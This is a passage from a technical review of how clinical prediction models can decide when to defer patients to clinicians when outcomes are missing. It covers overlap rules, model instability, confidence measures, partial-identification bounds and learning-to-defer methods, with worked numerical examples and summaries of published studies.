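To account for the other 600, developers can fit a second model that predicts how likely a patient's outcome is to be observed, and defer new patients to a human when that probability falls below a cut-off. The second model is easier to check than the risk model because the records show whether each past patient has a recorded outcome, so developers can test it on a random sample of the whole population.

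A low probability of observing an outcome and a low number of observed outcomes are different problems. If clinicians tested 2% of 50,000 similar patients, there are 1,000 observed outcomes, but the risk estimate depends heavily on how clinicians chose whom to test. If they tested nine of ten similar patients, selection can bias the estimate only slightly, but nine patients are too few for a precise estimate. A deferral rule that checks only the probability or only the count will miss one of these groups.

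Researchers who study treatment effects face a similar problem, since they can only compare treatments for kinds of patient who sometimes received each one. They often require at least a 10% probability of receiving each treatment. The group with hidden heart disease in the earlier example would meet that standard, because clinicians tested 135 of its 1,000 patients (13.5%). Yet the model's estimate was about 25 times too high for the untested patients. The estimated probability of being tested does not show whether clinicians chose whom to test for reasons linked to the disease.

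The second model can also extrapolate. A logistic regression can return an observation probability of 40% for a patient unlike anyone in the data, just as it can for a common kind of patient. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with measurements of iris flowers. The task was to find the region where two species overlap, using data that left out a third species. An existing method that relies only on estimated probabilities placed several flowers of the third species inside that region.

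### Describing the covered patients in words

Oberst and colleagues' method, OverRule, avoids this by first working out which kinds of patient occur in the data. It looks for the smallest region of feature combinations that still contains most past patients, such as 95% of them. To measure a region's size, it scatters artificial patients evenly over all possible combinations, including ones that no real patient has. It then searches for rules that include nearly all the real patients and as few artificial ones as possible.

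Within that region, an ordinary model estimates each patient's probability of receiving each treatment. OverRule identifies the patients for whom every relevant treatment had a high enough probability, then fits a second set of rules that approximately describes this group. A new patient is covered if they satisfy both sets of rules. The rules are short statements about characteristics such as age, sex and diagnoses, so a clinician can read and dispute them.

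The researchers tested a version of OverRule on about 65,000 patients with urinary tract infections at two academic medical centres, to find the patients whose records could be used to evaluate a published guideline on antibiotics. They counted a patient as covered if doctors had at least a 10% chance of prescribing what the guideline recommends. Most of the covered patients met a single rule, which selected women treated as outpatients. Another rule added women under 41 who were not in intensive care, had no bloodstream infection and had no history of several serious conditions or treatments. A specialist in infectious diseases recognised these as the ordinary cases for which the guideline is meant.

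The region contained 64% of all the patients. It also contained 96% of a group of about 14,000 whom the researchers had picked out by hand as clearly eligible for the guideline, so the rules rarely left out patients who belonged. For deferral, the opposite error matters more, because a patient whom the rules wrongly include will get an unsupported prediction. The researchers could measure this error in data from a job-training trial, where they knew who belonged to the region. The rules wrongly included about 15% of the people outside it, compared with about 10% for the underlying probability model, so making the rules readable reduced their accuracy.

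In another test, the researchers removed all men with an irregular heartbeat, about 5% of the patients, from a sample of the infection data and tested whether OverRule would detect the gap. Depending on the settings, the final rules excluded such men in 50% to 88% of runs. Many of the other gaps it found arose by chance. For example, no one in the sample had previously taken both of two uncommon antibiotics. A hospital that used these rules to decide when to defer would sometimes make predictions for a group that was missing from the data, and sometimes defer a patient because of an unusual but harmless combination of characteristics.

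All these tests concerned which treatment or programme people received. To apply the method to missing outcomes, developers would replace "received this treatment" with "had the outcome recorded". The version from the antibiotic test fits best because it only requires the recommended treatments to have a reasonable probability. Prediction likewise only requires a reasonable chance that the outcome was recorded, so groups in which every patient's outcome was recorded are not a problem. But the method assumes that no unrecorded factor influences the choice, which is at least as doubtful for decisions about testing patients as for prescriptions.

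### Refitting the model

Besides counts and observation probabilities, developers can check how much a patient's predicted risk depends on which patients happened to be in the dataset. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, define four levels of stability, from a model's average prediction down to its prediction for one individual. In simulations and case studies, they found that estimated risks were often considerably unstable, and that this eventually appeared as poor calibration in new patients. They attribute much of the instability to small datasets and recommend that developers always examine it while building a model.

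Developers usually use the bootstrap, as in the comparison of the two heart attack models. For each resample, they rebuild the model from the start, including any feature selection, and predict each patient's risk again. An instability plot shows the range of predictions for every patient, with the original prediction on the horizontal axis and the rebuilt models' predictions on the vertical axis.

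*Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* uses information from around birth to predict mental health problems at age seven. For a child with a predicted risk of 20%, the 95% range across refitted models was 10% to 30%. Any risk above 8% counted as high, so the child stays in the high-risk group throughout that range. The share of refitted models that would put the patient on the other side of the action threshold is therefore a more useful signal for deferral than the width of the range. If that share is 2%, the instability hardly affects the decision, but if it is 40%, the choice between treating and not treating depends largely on which past patients ended up in the dataset.

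Refitting a large neural network hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, so developers often train an ensemble of a few models that differ in their training data or random starting values. They average the models' predictions and treat the spread as a sign of uncertainty. The spread across five models is a rough measure of uncertainty for a single patient.

Instability detects a shortage of patients well, but a model can be stable for reasons other than having enough data. A model that ignored all features and predicted the average risk for everyone would barely change from one resample to the next. Models can also agree because they extrapolate in the same way. A decision tree divides patients at cut-off values, and its prediction stays constant beyond the last cut-off. If the oldest observed case is 80, a forest of such trees gives a 95-year-old the same prediction as an 80-year-old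 with the same other features, and refitting the forest may not reveal that it has no data on people of that age.

### Why refitted models can agree and all be wrong

Every resample comes from the same observed cases, so refitting cannot reveal a difference in risk between tested and untested patients that arises from unrecorded reasons for testing. In the hidden disease example, resampling the 135 tested patients gives estimates mostly between 22% and 37%, all far above the 1.2% risk among untested patients. More records of the same kind would only narrow the range of estimates around a value that is wrong for untested patients.

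Disagreement between models about unobserved cases is useful only if the models make different assumptions about those cases, as the ten cardiac arrest models did. Refitting any one of those models would have hidden most of the disagreement, because each refit would have treated the missing labels the same way.

### The model's own confidence

The cheapest signal requires no extra model. For a yes-or-no outcome, a prediction near 0% or 100% counts as confident and one near 50% as unconfident. A common measure is the entropy of the predicted risk p:

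H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This measure is 1 when p is 50%, about 0.47 when p is 10% and about 0.08 when p is 1%. The system defers the cases with the highest values. Like the penalty-based rule for abstention, the measure depends only on p, not on how many similar patients support that estimate.

Using an ensemble helps somewhat. If five models give a patient risks of 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 96%, the average is 20% and the entropy is high, so the system may defer the patient even though most of the models' predictions were confident. But averaging hides the reason for the uncertainty. Five predictions of 50% and five predictions spread evenly from 10% to 90% have the same average and so the same entropy, although only the second set suggests a lack of data.

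Three studies from 2026 show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. All three scored only cases that had a reference answer, so none tested the method on patients whose outcomes were missing.

#### Endoscopy images

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five neural networks to distinguish abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract. They trained the networks on 837 images that all had the same pixel dimensions and tested them on 5,909 images with other dimensions. The AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.994 when they divided the same collection into training and test images at random. Pixel dimensions may not be the only cause of the lower AUROC, since they can vary with the equipment and the part of the body, and 837 images is a small training set.

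The researchers then ranked the test images by the entropy of the average prediction and kept only the most confident quarter. Accuracy rose from 0.683 at full coverage to 0.852 at 25% coverage. Most of the improvement came from normal images, 98.5% of which the networks now classified correctly. Sensitivity, the share of abnormal images detected, rose to only 0.611, from 0.417 or 0.461 at full coverage (the paper gives both figures).

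These results imply that roughly 525 of the about 1,480 images in the most confident quarter were abnormal, and that the networks called about 200 of those normal. About 18% of the confident "normal" results were therefore wrong. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that abstention reliably picks out confident normal cases and that the other three quarters of the images need expert review. The first part of that conclusion seems too generous, because a clinic that skipped human review of the confident normal results would miss a good deal of disease.

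Confidence was somewhat informative. Entropy was higher on average for wrong predictions than for right ones, and it was high for mild ulcerative colitis, which even experts find hard to grade. But confidence was much less reliable on unfamiliar images, where a clinic would need it most, than when images were split randomly into training and test sets. With the random split, the most confident quarter of predictions contained no errors.

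Recalibration did not solve this. Adjusting the predicted probabilities using some of the unfamiliar images reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.172 to about 0.04. But the adjustment the researchers recommend leaves the order of the images unchanged, so at 25% coverage the system would still keep the same images, including the abnormal ones it missed. They also acknowledge that their method could not identify a change in the relation between images and diagnoses, which is a serious limitation when clinicians' unrecorded reasons for testing make that relation different in untested patients.

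#### Medical exam questions

A large language model can say that it does not know, which might be a more direct way to get it to defer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* with multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They used a language model to find and delete the fact that mattered most for answering each question, and they added an option to abstain.

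Annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions, which the researchers had given to Qwen models. They judged that a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests in 38 of them. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%), and on 2 of the 11 where they judged that a clinician would answer.

With only 38 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%, and other models may do better. The instructions may also have discouraged abstention by stating that one option was correct and asking the model to make its best effort to select it. In the wider set of experiments, which included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little. Offering the option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty more than deleting the key fact did. This is worrying for deferral because the uncertainty depended more on the question's format than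 on whether it contained enough information to answer.

Here, the missing information was a fact about the patient, which a clinician could ask for. A shortage of past outcomes is harder for a language model to detect because it leaves no gap in the patient's description.

#### Epilepsy treatment in Uganda

Confidence performed much better in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). A language model read the clinic notes of children at two Ugandan referral centres and predicted which combination of anti-seizure drugs the doctor would prescribe. Without adaptation, the model tended to follow Western prescribing habits, so the researchers had it build up written guidance by comparing its suggestions with the actual prescriptions for 50 patients from the first centre.

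The guidance changed over 15 rounds, and the system kept the five versions that did best on a separate set of 20 patients. For a new visit, the system uses each version to produce a ranked list of three drug combinations. A combination scores highly if it appears on several lists, especially in first place, and the system uses the score as its confidence. The method is a kind of ensemble that uses different versions of the guidance instead of different models.

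| Visits included | Agreement with the doctor, first centre | Agreement with the doctor, second centre |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

The second centre is the stronger test because the system was not trained on its patients. But both centres treated the same disease in the same country, so these patients probably differed less from the training patients than a kind of patient with no records would. Prescriptions for a single drug were also much easier to predict than those for several. At first visits to the first centre, one of the system's three suggestions matched the prescription for about 90% of children on a single drug, but only 31% of children on several. The confident quarter may therefore consist largely of simple prescriptions, in which case deferral would be useful for saving specialists' time but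 less informative about unusual patients.

Rajesh and colleagues chose the confidence thresholds retrospectively, on the same data they used to report the results. A clinic would have to fix its threshold in advance, and any guarantee about the error rate would require separate data. They also stress that agreement with the doctor does not prove that a treatment was best for the child, because the doctors' choices depended partly on which drugs were available and affordable. The 99% figure therefore shows that the system's confidence can be used to identify cases where it will match local practice, but not how often the children's seizures stopped.

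### A group that passes every check

Developers can combine these signals by deferring a patient to a human when any one signal crosses its cut-off. The algorithm then handles fewer patients, but the system catches rare patients, seldom-tested patients and patients with unstable predictions. It can still miss a group like the one described next.

Suppose 1,000 past patients have identical records. Clinicians gave 400 of them an invasive test and found 4 cases of disease. They avoided testing patients who looked frail, but did not record who looked frail, and frail patients have the disease more often. Of the 600 untested patients, 60 have it.

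For a new patient with the same record, there are 400 similar cases with observed outcomes, and the upper limit for the risk among them is about 2.3%. The observation probability is 40%. Refitted models give risks between roughly 0.3% and 2%, and the predicted risk of 1% has an entropy of only 0.08. With an action threshold of 5%, none of these measures leads to deferral, and the recommendation is not to treat. But 10% of the untested patients have the disease, and the rate in the whole group is 6.4%, which is above the threshold.

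To find this group, the developers would need information from outside the table, such as a clinician's account of who does not get the test, or results from some of the patients who went without it.

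## Bounding the risk when outcomes are missing

The prediction of 1% for the group with untested frail patients was wrong because it assumed that the 400 tested patients were representative of all 1,000. Developers can avoid relying on such an assumption by calculating the full range of risks compatible with the records. Economists call this approach partial identification. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes identification problems, which remain however large the sample grows, from statistical error, which arises because the sample is finite.

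Under a simple deferral rule, the algorithm defers to a human when the range of possible risks contains the action threshold, and predicts otherwise.

### Every risk compatible with the records

Of the original 1,000 patients with identical records, clinicians tested 400 and found 40 with the disease. Suppose the treatment has serious side effects, so doctors reserve it for patients with a risk of 20% or more. If none of the 600 untested patients has the disease, the group's risk is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If all of them have it, the risk is 640 in 1,000, or 64%. The records are consistent with any risk in this range. Because the range includes 20%, the algorithm defers.

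Without assumptions about the missing outcomes, the width of the range equals the share of patients whose outcomes are missing, which here is 60%. The rule also flags the group with the frail patients, which no earlier check did. With 4 known cases among the 1,000 patients in that group, the risk could be anywhere from 0.4% to 60.4%, a range that includes that example's threshold of 5%.

### Assumptions about the untested patients

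Clinicians usually test the patients who worry them most, so developers may be willing to assume that untested patients are at no higher risk than tested ones. Under that assumption, at most 60 of the 600 untested patients would have the disease, and the group's risk would lie between 4% and 10%. The whole range is below 20%, so the algorithm can predict and advise against treatment.

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applied the same idea to early COVID-19 testing. Restricting only the direction in which testing was selective gave considerably more informative bounds than an earlier set. The fatality rate is deaths divided by infections, so lowering the upper bound on infections raises the lower bound on the fatality rate. The resulting range excluded flu-like fatality rates, which people were still speculating about at the time.

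The assumption can also be badly wrong. For the group with frail patients, it gives a risk range of 0.4% to 1%, so the algorithm would recommend with high confidence against treatment that these patients should have.

A less one-sided assumption limits how much the two groups can differ in either direction. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses such a limit to bound a model's average error on the cases it predicts worst, but the same limit works for the risk in one group of patients. Let p be the risk among tested patients, and suppose the odds of disease among untested patients are within a factor Γ (gamma) of the odds among tested ones. The risk among untested patients then lies between

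p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

When Γ is 1, tested and untested patients have the same risk. When p is 10% and Γ is 2, the risk among the untested is between 5.3% and 18.2%. The average risk across the 400 tested and 600 untested patients is then between 7.2% and 14.9%.

| Assumption about the 600 untested patients | Possible risk for the group | Decision at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
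| None | 4% to 64% | Defer |
| Their risk is no higher than among tested patients | 4% to 10% | Predict |
| Their odds of disease are within a factor of 2 | 7.2% to 14.9% | Predict |
| Their odds of disease are within a factor of 5 | 5.3% to 25.4% | Defer |

The decision changes when the group's risk reaches 20%, which happens if 160 of the 600 untested patients have the disease. The odds of disease among untested patients would then be 0.36, about 3.3 times the odds of 0.11 among tested patients.

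Few clinicians could say whether a factor of 3.3 is plausible, but developers can restate it as testing rates. With 160 undetected cases, 200 of the 1,000 patients would have the disease. Clinicians would have tested 40 of those 200 (20%) and 360 of the 800 healthy patients (45%). By Bayes' rule, the odds of being tested are then higher for healthy patients than for sick ones by the same factor of 3.3. Developers can ask clinicians whether they could have tested sick patients that much less often than healthy ones. This seems unlikely for a cheap blood test but is quite possible for an invasive procedure that frail patients tolerate badly.

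Allowing for only a small factor can be unsafe. In the group with frail patients, the true factor was 11, and the algorithm would have deferred only if the developers had allowed for a factor of at least 8.2. In the example of heart disease that the electrocardiogram did not show, the odds differed by a factor of 36 in the other direction.

*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) suggests choosing such factors from expert judgement or from data, and checking whether some outcomes are missing for purely administrative reasons. Its factor multiplies the risk instead of the odds. With a factor of 2, the untested patients' risk would be between 5% and 20%, and the group's between 7% and 16%. Developers have to state which definition they use because the two give different ranges.

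Knowing that some outcomes are missing for administrative reasons can narrow the range. Suppose clinicians ordered the test for 200 of the 600 untested patients, but the scanner broke down. These patients should resemble the tested ones, so about 20 of them have the disease. That leaves only the other 400 in doubt and shrinks the assumption-free range from 4–64% to 6–46%. The algorithm would still defer without further assumptions, but advice against treatment would hold up to a factor of about 4.8 for the remaining patients. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) took this approach to HIV prevalence in Malawi, separating results more likely to be missing at random from those probably missing for reasons related to infection. It recommends that researchers record why each outcome is missing, which a hospital could do with little effort.

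### Adding sampling error

These ranges are based on a rate of exactly 10% among tested patients, but the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 7% to 13%. Using 7% for the lower end and 13% for the upper end widens the factor-of-2 range from 7.2–14.9% to about 5–19%. The algorithm can still predict at a factor of 2, but it would now defer at a factor of about 2.2 instead of 3.3.

With ten times as many patients, the range would be about 6% to 16%. More data of the same kind could never narrow it further than 7.2% to 14.9%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the missing outcomes. Mansouri also separates these two sources of uncertainty, reporting the range that would remain with unlimited data and then adding a margin for the finite sample.

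Sampling error matters most when no observed patient had the outcome, because multiplying odds of zero by any factor still gives zero. Suppose doctors continued treatment for 30 comatose patients, none of whom recovered, and withdrew it from 70 others with similar findings. Using the observed rate of 0% would make recovery look impossible for the whole group, whatever the factor. The developers should instead start from the upper limit for 30 patients without a recovery, which is 9.5%. With a factor of 2, the chance of recovery for the whole group could then be as high as 15%.

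### Deferring treatment recommendations

Much of the research on range-based deferral concerns the choice between two treatments. One outcome is always missing, because doctors see what happened under the treatment they gave but not what would have happened under the other. The treatment effect for a type of patient is the average difference between the two outcomes, and zero serves as the action threshold. If the range for the effect includes zero, either treatment could be better.

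*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) estimates a range for a treatment's effect on an individual patient. The range allows for a lack of similar past patients, for similar patients who all received the same treatment, and for a hidden confounder, which is an unrecorded influence on both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The method trains an ensemble of neural networks, which should disagree where data are scarce. Each network produces a lower and an upper limit for the effect, assuming that hidden confounding changes the odds of treatment by no more than a chosen factor. The method averages the lower limits and the upper limits separately, then moves each average outwards by two standard deviations of the ensemble's values.

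In a simulation, the researchers knew how strong the confounding was. They generated 50 datasets for each strength, with 1,000 training cases each. Their algorithm recommended treatment only when the whole range showed a benefit, and otherwise left the patient untreated. The table shows how far its average results were from those of the best possible policy (squared error, multiplied by 100).

| True factor | Assumed factor 1.6 | Assumed factor 2.7 | Assumed factor 4.5 |
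|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 2.7 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4.5 | 3.99 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Assuming too little confounding raised the error much more than assuming too much. With a true factor of 4.5, assuming 1.6 raised the error about thirtyfold, while the opposite mistake raised it about fivefold. But this comparison depends on the simulation defaulting to no treatment. Assuming too much confounding would do more harm in a disease where untreated patients quickly get worse.

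A second experiment tested deferral itself on IHDP, a dataset of real records about infants to which researchers add simulated outcomes so that they know the true effects. Jesson and colleagues created a confounder by hiding one feature from the model. For each case, they found the smallest factor at which the range reached zero, then deferred cases in order, starting with the lowest factor. (In the running example, this factor is 3.3.) A hospital can therefore choose how many patients to defer without first agreeing on how strong the confounding is.

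Among the cases the algorithm did not defer, the combined range led to fewer wrong recommendations than either ensemble disagreement or the confounding factor alone. The paper shows these results only as curves, without numerical error rates. No expert took part, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to the deferred cases.

Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, include this rule in a broader framework for recommending treatments to individual patients. Their system defers when the range for the treatment effect includes zero, or when overlap is poor, meaning that doctors almost always or almost never gave the treatment to patients with these features. The system estimates the probability of treatment in much the same way as an observation probability.

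The researchers applied the framework to patients admitted with heart failure who then developed kidney injury. Doctors must decide whether to reduce these patients' diuretics, the drugs that remove excess fluid, or to maintain or increase them. Reducing the dose may protect the kidneys but can leave the heart under strain. No clear guideline exists, so doctors had treated similar patients differently, and the method needs this variation. The data covered 2,157 hospital stays, and the researchers kept 530 of them for testing.

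The algorithm deferred on 69 of the 530 test cases because of poor overlap, meaning that the estimated probability of maintaining or increasing the dose was below 21% or above 90%. Adding the condition on the treatment effect deferred another 139, or about 30% of the rest. (The paper gives the number remaining after the overlap check as both 461 and 481.) The assumed confounding factor was only about 1.1, and the calculation included no margin for sampling error. For roughly three in ten of the remaining patients, a hidden influence that changed the odds of treatment by about a tenth could have reversed the recommendation. The researchers included about 200 features and every factor their clinical partners named, but they point out that no test on the data can rule out hidden confounding.

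The main results come from a version that deferred only for poor overlap. Under the two best models, patients would on average have recovered an estimated 41% to 46% of their lost kidney function, compared with 22% under the treatment doctors actually gave. Reducing the dose for everyone gave 38%, and the difference between this and the two models was not statistically significant. These estimates also assume no hidden confounding, so they are weak evidence for the system and even weaker evidence for the range-based deferral rule.

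Gutman and colleagues argue that clinicians rarely need advice about patients they always treat the same way. That is reasonable when good evidence supports the usual treatment. After cardiac arrest, however, doctors may consistently withdraw treatment because they mistakenly believe that nobody could recover. If the algorithm defers in these cases, it returns the decision to doctors who hold that belief.

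### Narrowing the range with medical knowledge

Information from outside the patients' records can narrow the range without an assumption about how clinicians chose whom to test. Suppose a survey shows that 3% of a hospital's 10,000 patients, or 300 people, have the disease. If clinicians have already found 180 of them, at most 120 cases remain undetected. Even if all 120 were among the 600 untested patients in the running example, the group's risk would be 16%. The range is now 4% to 16%, and the algorithm can predict. But the survey must cover the hospital's own patients, since people in hospital are usually sicker than the general public.

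Differences between clinicians can also narrow the range, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops bounds that use them. For example, suppose the 1,000 patients were randomly split between two doctors, 500 each. One doctor tested 320 patients and found 30 cases, so the risk among that doctor's patients is between 6% and 42%. The other tested 80 and found 10, which gives a range of 2% to 86%. Both groups should have the same underlying risk, so, ignoring sampling error, it must lie in both ranges, which means between 6% and 42%. The algorithm would still defer at a 20% threshold, but this range is much narrower than the 4–64% for all the patients pooled together. This reasoning fails if the hospital sends sicker patients to the doctor who tests more.

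Balachandar, Garg and Pierson built medical knowledge into a full risk model. It gives each patient a risk score based on recorded features and an unrecorded component, which stands for things such as how ill the patient looks. The probability of a test rises with this score, but can also depend on other influences, such as screening policy or access to care. The model then adds two constraints:

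- The prevalence constraint fixes the average risk in the whole population at a known value.
- The expertise constraint requires that certain features affect testing only through the patient's risk. Height, for instance, may not influence who gets a cancer test unless it influences the risk of cancer.

The expertise constraint lets the model learn from patients without results. If taller women get more tests than otherwise similar women, the model attributes the difference to higher risk, because the constraint rules out other explanations.

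The researchers proved, for a special case of the model, that fixing one quantity does not on average make the estimates of the others less precise. They also generated 200 artificial datasets for a version of the model with yes-or-no outcomes. Both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and brought them closer to the true values, although the expertise constraint did not make the estimated size of the unrecorded component more accurate. This was a favourable test because the datasets followed the model's assumptions. A wrong prevalence figure could make the estimates more precise but less accurate.

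The researchers also applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a health research database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. With no assumptions about the others, the overall risk could be from about 1.5% to 50.5%. The researchers used published cancer statistics to fix it at 2%, which implies a risk of about 1% among women without a mammogram. They did not apply the expertise constraint to age, genetic risk, race or deprivation, because these can affect testing for reasons other than risk.

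Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth. Among untested women who attended a later follow-up visit, the rates were 4.1% and 1.6%. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups, which is modest but similar to that of established breast cancer models. The follow-up result is unusual and valuable because it tests predictions for women whose outcomes were originally missing. But women who return may differ from those who don't, and their cancers appeared later, when they were older. The result therefore supports the model's ranking of untested women more than the specific risks it predicts for them.

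Without the prevalence constraint, the model predicted that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts established medical evidence. Mammograms are uncommon before age 50 in Britain, and the younger women who had one were at unusually high risk. Fixing the overall prevalence stopped the model from assigning a similarly high risk to young women who had not had one.

This approach gives a probability distribution for each estimate rather than the full range of possible risks. The distribution depends on the constraints and the assumed form of the model, so it may exclude risks that the records and the known prevalence would allow. The approach also requires a measured prevalence, which no registry can supply for recovery after cardiac arrest because withdrawing treatment hides whether many patients would have recovered.

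### The objection that everyone gets deferred

One objection to assumption-free ranges is that they would make the algorithm defer to a human for nearly every patient, leaving it of little use to a hospital. At a 20% treatment threshold, the algorithm could advise against treatment only in groups missing fewer than 20% of outcomes. If clinicians had tested 40% of a group, it could advise treatment only if at least half of the tested patients had the disease. For cardiac arrest patients, with a threshold of 1%, it could not report a chance of recovery below the threshold if doctors had withdrawn treatment from at least one in 100 similar patients.

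Manski acknowledges that many researchers prefer to report a single estimate, but he replies that ranges show the trade-off between the strength of an assumption and the strength of the conclusion. In the running example, a reported risk of 10% or 4% depends on an assumption about the untested patients, but a doctor who reads only the number cannot see that assumption. If the developers instead state that their advice holds up to a factor of 3.3, a clinician who knows how the department chooses patients for testing can disagree.

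This is a good argument for stating the assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption true. Developers could choose a small factor just because it lets the algorithm predict for more patients. Manski criticises researchers who select assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion, and choosing a factor this way would be an example. This would be harder to do if developers agreed on the factor with clinicians before calculating coverage, or if they reported the factor at which each recommendation changes.

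The rule also treats deferral as the safe choice whenever the range contains the threshold. With a range of 4% to 64%, the records are not enough to make the decision, but the clinician who receives the case may have little more information. Whether to defer therefore also depends on how often that clinician would be wrong.

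## Comparing the algorithm with the clinician

Deferring helps a patient only if the clinician does better than the algorithm would have. Some deferral rules rely on this being true for every patient the model is unsure about, while others use past decisions to estimate which patients it is true for.

### Chow's rule

The fixed penalty for abstaining comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition, published in 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, a system abstains when its expected error exceeds the penalty, c.

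In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved that Chow's rule is the right one if the human's expected loss is the same for every patient. They illustrate how it can fail with a model that detects melanoma but often misses the kind without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model defers those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should predict despite its uncertainty. For diseases the doctor knows well, it should defer more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

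### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues call their alternative learning to defer. The training data hold each past patient's features, outcome and human judgement, and training minimises the loss of whoever makes the final decision:

L = Σ [(1 − s) × ℓ(y, model) + s × ℓ(y, clinician) + s × γ]

The sum runs over patients. The deferral indicator s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it predicts, y is the true outcome, and ℓ measures how wrong a judgement is. The optional penalty γ accounts for the clinician's time. If the clinician's loss is the same number k for every patient, each deferral adds k + γ to the sum, and the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

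Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when ℓ simply counts errors and γ is zero. The system should defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

Here x stands for the patient's features and m for the clinician's judgement. The left side is the chance that the clinician is right about a patient with these features. The right side is the chance that the most likely outcome is the true one, which is the larger of p and 1 − p for a risk of p. The left side can be larger even when the model of the record is perfect, because the clinician may know things that are not in the record.

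The two rules can disagree in both directions, as three hypothetical kinds of patient show:

| Predicted risk | Model's best guess is right | Clinician is right | Chow's rule, c = 0.2 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97% | Predict | Defer |
| 30% | 70% | 85% | Defer | Defer |
| 45% | 55% | 50% | Defer | Predict |

Counting all errors equally is rarely right in medicine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a clinician would find 80 of them but also treat 150 healthy people. The clinician would make 170 errors, while a model that predicts "no disease" for everyone would make only 100, so the simple rule keeps these patients with the model. But a 20% action threshold implies that missing an ill patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one. With that weighting, the clinician's errors total 230 and the model's total 400, so the system should defer. Mozannar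 and Sontag's general formula allows unequal weights, but developers have to specify them.

The formula also assumes that clinicians judge a deferred case as they would have without the algorithm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this assumption.

### Training the model and the deferral rule

The simplest way to build such a system is in stages. Developers train one model to predict the outcome and a second to predict whether the clinician will be right. The system defers whenever the clinician's estimated probability of being right is higher than the first model's.

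Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the model is too simple to fit every patient. In their example, an expert is always right about the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only separate the two labels with a straight line. No line works for both groups, so a classifier trained on everyone does badly on each. A classifier that could ignore the expert's group would do as well as possible on the other. Mozannar and Sontag allow this by adding "defer" as a label and training one model on all the labels together, with a reward for deferring whenever the expert was right.

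Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that staged training, in the worst case, adds at least 1/(d + 1) to the error rate, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifier is. For a linear classifier with nine numerical features, d is 10, so the worst-case increase is at least 9 percentage points. This lower limit shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible.

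*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a practical drawback of joint training. A model that specialises in the cases it keeps gives useless predictions for the cases it defers, so clinicians can't consult it about those patients, and the hospital can't fall back on it when no clinician is free.

### Errors that nobody recorded

All these methods need the true outcome to judge both the model and the human. For this reason, Leitão and colleagues conclude that learning to defer cannot handle selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) had already pointed out that nobody can assess the accuracy of humans or machines on cases without labels.

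In the running example, clinicians found 40 cases among the 400 patients they tested. If the test is accurate, every tested patient got the right diagnosis, so the clinicians' sensitivity appears to be 100%. But if 3% of the 600 untested patients were ill, the clinicians missed 18 cases, and their sensitivity was 40 out of 58, or 69%.

| Untested patients with the disease | Cases missed | Clinicians' sensitivity | Patients judged correctly |
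|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 18 | 69% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 60 | 40% | 94.0% |
| 100% | 600 | 6% | 40.0% |

The records are consistent with every row. In the group with untested frail patients, clinicians found 4 cases and missed 60, so their sensitivity was also 6%. A deferral rule trained on those records would treat these clinicians as infallible.

Unequal testing makes this worse. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often for that group. But in the earlier example of two groups with equal risk, clinicians found 40 of 100 cases in the group they tested more and 20 of 100 in the other. Clinicians look perfect in both groups when only tested patients are counted, so the rule has no basis for treating the groups differently.

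Using only tested patients also misstates the model's accuracy. In the running example, a model that always predicts "no disease" is right about 90% of tested patients, compared with 100% for clinicians, so deferral appears to prevent 10 errors per 100 patients. Across all 1,000 patients, however, clinicians find only the 40 cases that the model would miss, so deferral prevents 4 errors per 100. The number of undetected cases doesn't change this figure, because both the model and the clinicians get those cases wrong. Suppose the hospital decides that deferral must prevent at least 5 errors per 100 patients to justify the clinicians' time and the risks of the test. A rule trained on tested patients would then defer the whole group, while a rule trained on everyone's outcomes would not.

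### Deferring the wrong patients

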